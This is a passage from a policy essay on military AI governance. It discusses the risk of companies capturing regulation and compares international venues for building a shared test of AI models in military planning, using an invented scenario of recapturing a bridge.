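Closer ties between the two subjects would bring the same AI companies into more of the discussions. In their SIPRI essay of 26 November 2026, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn of regulatory capture, meaning that companies invited to help with policy gain undue influence over it.

REAIM has included companies from the start, and the A Coruña text urges states to strengthen links with industry. The General Assembly asked for companies' views in 2024. Many governments welcome companies' involvement because companies build and maintain much of the technology, but these governments insist that decisions belong to states alone. Blanchard and Bruun argue that, besides formal control, a government needs enough knowledge to set the terms of companies' involvement and judge their advice for itself.

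In military planning, for example, a developer that helped to write the test would have an interest in including tasks that its own model performed well. It could do this without lying, by recommending short, tidy problems with clear answers, which are easier to mark, and leaving out the muddled ones that staff officers face every day.

The warning also applies to the proposals for the AI summits. Velasco and colleagues, two of whom were from Google DeepMind, would give the leading developers a place in the core group. Both list their affiliation openly, and a memo on frontier AI would probably be worse without anyone who had worked at a developer. But governments should know who is advising them before they let the same firms shape rules for military customers.

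Separating the two subjects does not remove the danger of capture, because a defence ministry that deals with a developer on its own may depend on it even more. Defence ministries could better judge a company's claims if they could consult the people at AI safety institutes who can test frontier models and do not sell them. The danger of capture is therefore a strong argument against letting companies write or mark the tests, but not against closer ties between civilian and military officials.

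### One task: testing a model for military planning

A brigade's staff might ask a model for three ways to recapture a bridge. To evaluate the model, testers would first have to define a good plan as one that keeps the troops supplied, avoids the hospital on the far bank and allows for what the enemy might do next. They would give the same problem to human planners for comparison, and to the model many times, because one good answer is weak evidence. They would also need a rule for retesting the model when the developer changed it.

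Nobody would have to reveal a real plan. The testers could write problems about an invented country with a river and two armies. They could publish some of the problems and keep others secret so that developers could not train their models on them. Each real army could then add its own classified problems.

The table compares what each proposal would bring to this task.

| Proposal | States | Expertise | Information | What it most lacks |
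|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put military use on the summits' agenda | The United States and China usually attend | Strong on models, weak on planning | Mainly civilian tests | Military users |
| Share tests and incident reports | Any that are willing | Both kinds | Some failures in military use | A reason for armies to report |
| Work through the UN | Almost all, but the United States is opposed | Scientists and diplomats in separate bodies | Mostly public | American support |
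| Use a US–China channel | The two leading AI powers | Depends on whom they send | Potentially very relevant, but closely guarded | Trust |
| Strengthen the boundary | No agreement between states needed | Divides the two kinds | Stays on each side | Contact between experts |

A firmer boundary is the worst fit, because the task needs model testers and military planners to work on the same problems. It may still be a good way to protect universities. The UN has the widest membership and could give a finished test more legitimacy than any other body could, but it is a poor place to write one. The AI summits have the model testers and could publicise the result, though the hosts would have to bring in military planners, who have never taken part in their meetings.

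Shared testing looks like the most promising first step, because a few willing governments could begin without a new mandate. The British and American institutes already have links with defence bodies. Their staff could work with military planners and lawyers to write the first test problems, then present them for criticism at the REAIM summit in Nairobi and the AI summit in Geneva.

China would probably be missing at that stage, and the bilateral dialogue is the obvious way to reach it. Bessent has said he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, and an invented bridge would be a fairly harmless addition to that exchange. But he also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models, so neither side is likely to show the other how its own model performed.

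Governments could agree on a method for testing military AI long before they knew how to verify its use. A limit on weapons works only if each side can check that the other is keeping to it, but an army benefits from a good test even if its rival never uses one. An army that cheats on its own test mostly deceives its own commanders. Verification would still be desirable, because other countries could suffer from the resulting mistake.

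Incident reports are harder to obtain because each one exposes a real weakness. Without them, testers would have to guess which mistakes matter most in the field, and their tests might miss faults that officers had already found.
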